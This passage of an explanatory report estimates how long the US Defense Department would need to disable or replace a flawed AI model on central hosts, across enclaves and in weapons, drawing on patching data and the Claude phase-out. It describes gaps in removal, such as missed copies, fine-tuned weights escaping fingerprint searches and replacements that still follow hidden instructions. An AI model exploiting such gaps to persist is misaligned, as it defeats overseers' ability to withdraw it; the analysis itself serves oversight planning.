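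The formula also holds only if the rate of removal is constant. Suppose 90 of 100 copies have a half-life of two weeks, and the other 10 are hard to reach and have a half-life of six months. About 14 copies would remain after two months. An official who fitted a single half-life to that result would get about three weeks and expect the last copy to be gone after five months. Removing the last of the 10 hard-to-reach copies would take about 25 months on average.

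The missile-defense alert that was 13 months overdue could fit either such a slow group or a constant rate. With a two-month half-life, about one overdue flaw in 90 would stay open that long, so auditors picking striking examples from a long list of flaws would easily find one.

The rate can also rise as a deadline approaches. Emil Michael put the Claude phase-out at 90 percent complete after 195 days, which gives a half-life of about 59 days, again close to two months. At that rate, about 7 percent of the work would have remained on October 5, when the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The formula therefore underestimated the speed of the last tenth of the work, although Michael did not define his percentage.

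The calculation also assumes that each copy is replaced independently of the others, which is unrealistic if they share a problem. If every unit is waiting for the same approval, they may all replace their copies within days of getting it, so 100 copies would take hardly longer than 10. The last copy would then be replaced sooner than the formula predicts, unless the approval itself is slow.

A missed copy matters more than any of these changes because the formula covers only copies that somebody is trying to remove. If a search finds each copy with 95 percent probability, the chance of finding all 10 is about 60 percent, and the chance of finding all 100 is less than 1 percent. On average, 5 of the 100 would stay in use until someone came across them.

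### A model on one central host

When every application uses a model on one server, the time it takes to disable the model depends mostly on how soon officials decide to do it and who controls the server. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order, so the department could probably disable a model in GenAI.mil within a day of deciding to.

At the Defense Department, the person who has to replace a flawed model may work for a cloud provider or, in the case of Maven, for Palantir. Anthropic could not have replaced the model for them, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

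Replacement would probably take one to five months. One month assumes that the department meets its goal of fielding a new model within 30 days and that the existing prompts work with it. Five months is roughly what Maven needed, if Michael's account is right.

The shorter time is more plausible than it was in February because the department now has several companies' models to choose from.

### Copies in many enclaves

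An enclave is a set of systems inside one security boundary, often with its own administrators. If each enclave has its own copy of the weights, someone has to remove the copy from each one. At the finance agency's pace, removing every copy would take about 8.5 months for 10 enclaves and 15 months for 100, counting from when the order reaches them.

An emergency order should be much faster. If units replaced half of the remaining copies each week, they would replace the last of 10 after about four weeks and the last of 100 after seven or eight. There is no public data on whether units could keep up that pace, because officials redacted the compliance dates in the Ivanti audit.

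Cyber Command could also disconnect an enclave that was slow to act. This would protect other networks from an agent inside the enclave, but people there could still use the model. Headquarters could reduce the harm more by ordering administrators of the busiest servers to act first, since one copy of the model might handle more requests than the next 20 combined.

Replacing a model also requires approving a substitute. If central testing takes three months and units keep the old model until testing ends, they would remove the last of 10 copies after about 11.5 months and the last of 100 after about 18 months. Where staff can do the work by hand, units could instead disable the old model immediately and work manually until the substitute arrives.

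Some enclaves may also insist on their own tests, with good reason if their prompts and data differ from those in the central tests. The time the department needs to replace the model everywhere would then depend on the slowest enclave's approval process.

### A model in a weapon or a disconnected unit

GAO reports that the department has invested billions of dollars in AI for military operations, including for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The models in weapons are probably smaller and more specialized than Claude, and the developer or a weapons contractor may have trained them for one task.

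How fast a crew could disable such a model depends on the weapon's design. If the weapon has a mode that works without the model, the crew could receive an order by radio or satellite to use that mode, perhaps within a day. The weights would stay on board but would not run. If the weapon can't work without the model, disabling the model takes the weapon out of service, and a commander may well accept the risk of leaving the model on.

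Replacing a flawed model in a weapon would take longer than replacing one in an office. Suppose engineers need three months to test a new model on the whole weapon, and the weapon is on a ship that may not return to port until six months after testing ends. The crew would get the new model three to nine months after the engineers received it. If the program also tests changes together every six months, the range becomes 3 to 15 months. These times are illustrative, since the only public figure for testing weapon patches is one program's statement to GAO that it could take months.

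A disconnected unit on land might have to wait for someone to bring the new weights on a drive. The old model could also remain on a spare laptop or backup disc, and staff could reload it by mistake months later, as some units reloaded old software during exercises in 2014.

The Claude phase-out might have tested this scenario. CBS News reported that commanders had to remove Anthropic's products from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. The department has not said publicly which of these systems used Claude, how they used it, or how long any of them took to change.

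### How far models resemble patches

There are good reasons to expect the military to remove a flawed AI model faster than it applies patches. The finance agency had about 15,000 machines to patch, while a large model needs expensive servers and may run on only a few dozen across the department. Most users reach it through a central service. Units receive many notices about software flaws, but an order to withdraw a dangerous AI model would be unusual enough to get senior officials' attention. The department can also switch off a model without waiting for a supplier to write a fix, whereas in January 2024 units had to wait for Ivanti's first patch.

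Approval could also become quicker. The department's AI strategy calls for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", according to Lawfare, and it sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target obstacles to AI adoption. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework", so Congress may want faster fielding as well.

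But most of these reasons apply to disabling a model. Replacing one is harder than patching, partly because a patch is supposed to change only the flaw, whereas a new model may answer every request a little differently.

Fine-tuning makes a flawed model slower to replace. To fine-tune a model, engineers continue its training on their own examples, such as a unit's past reports, which produces new weights that can't be used with a different model. If the original model is unsafe, its fine-tuned versions may be unsafe too, and engineers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the substitute. They can do this fairly quickly if they kept the examples, but it could take months if a contractor has them or nobody does.

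Vulnerability scanners may also be less useful for finding AI models. They identify software by signs such as version numbers, and may not recognize a model inside another company's product. Administrators can search for a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, but any change to the file produces a different code, so a search for the original weights would miss fine-tuned and compressed versions.

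A quick response seems more likely when the model runs as a central service, at least if the goal is to disable it. Patching times may underestimate how long it would take to replace a model across many enclaves or in weapons, because they measure how long units take to install a fix that already exists and needs little reworking.

Faster approval could also lead officials to accept a replacement with the same flaw as the withdrawn model. Many language models can follow instructions hidden in a document, so even a model from another company may have this flaw. Before installing the replacement, engineers would need to repeat the tests that exposed the flaw. Congress's assessment framework could make this routine, but Lawfare warned that the department might implement it with less emphasis on safety than the law's text suggests.
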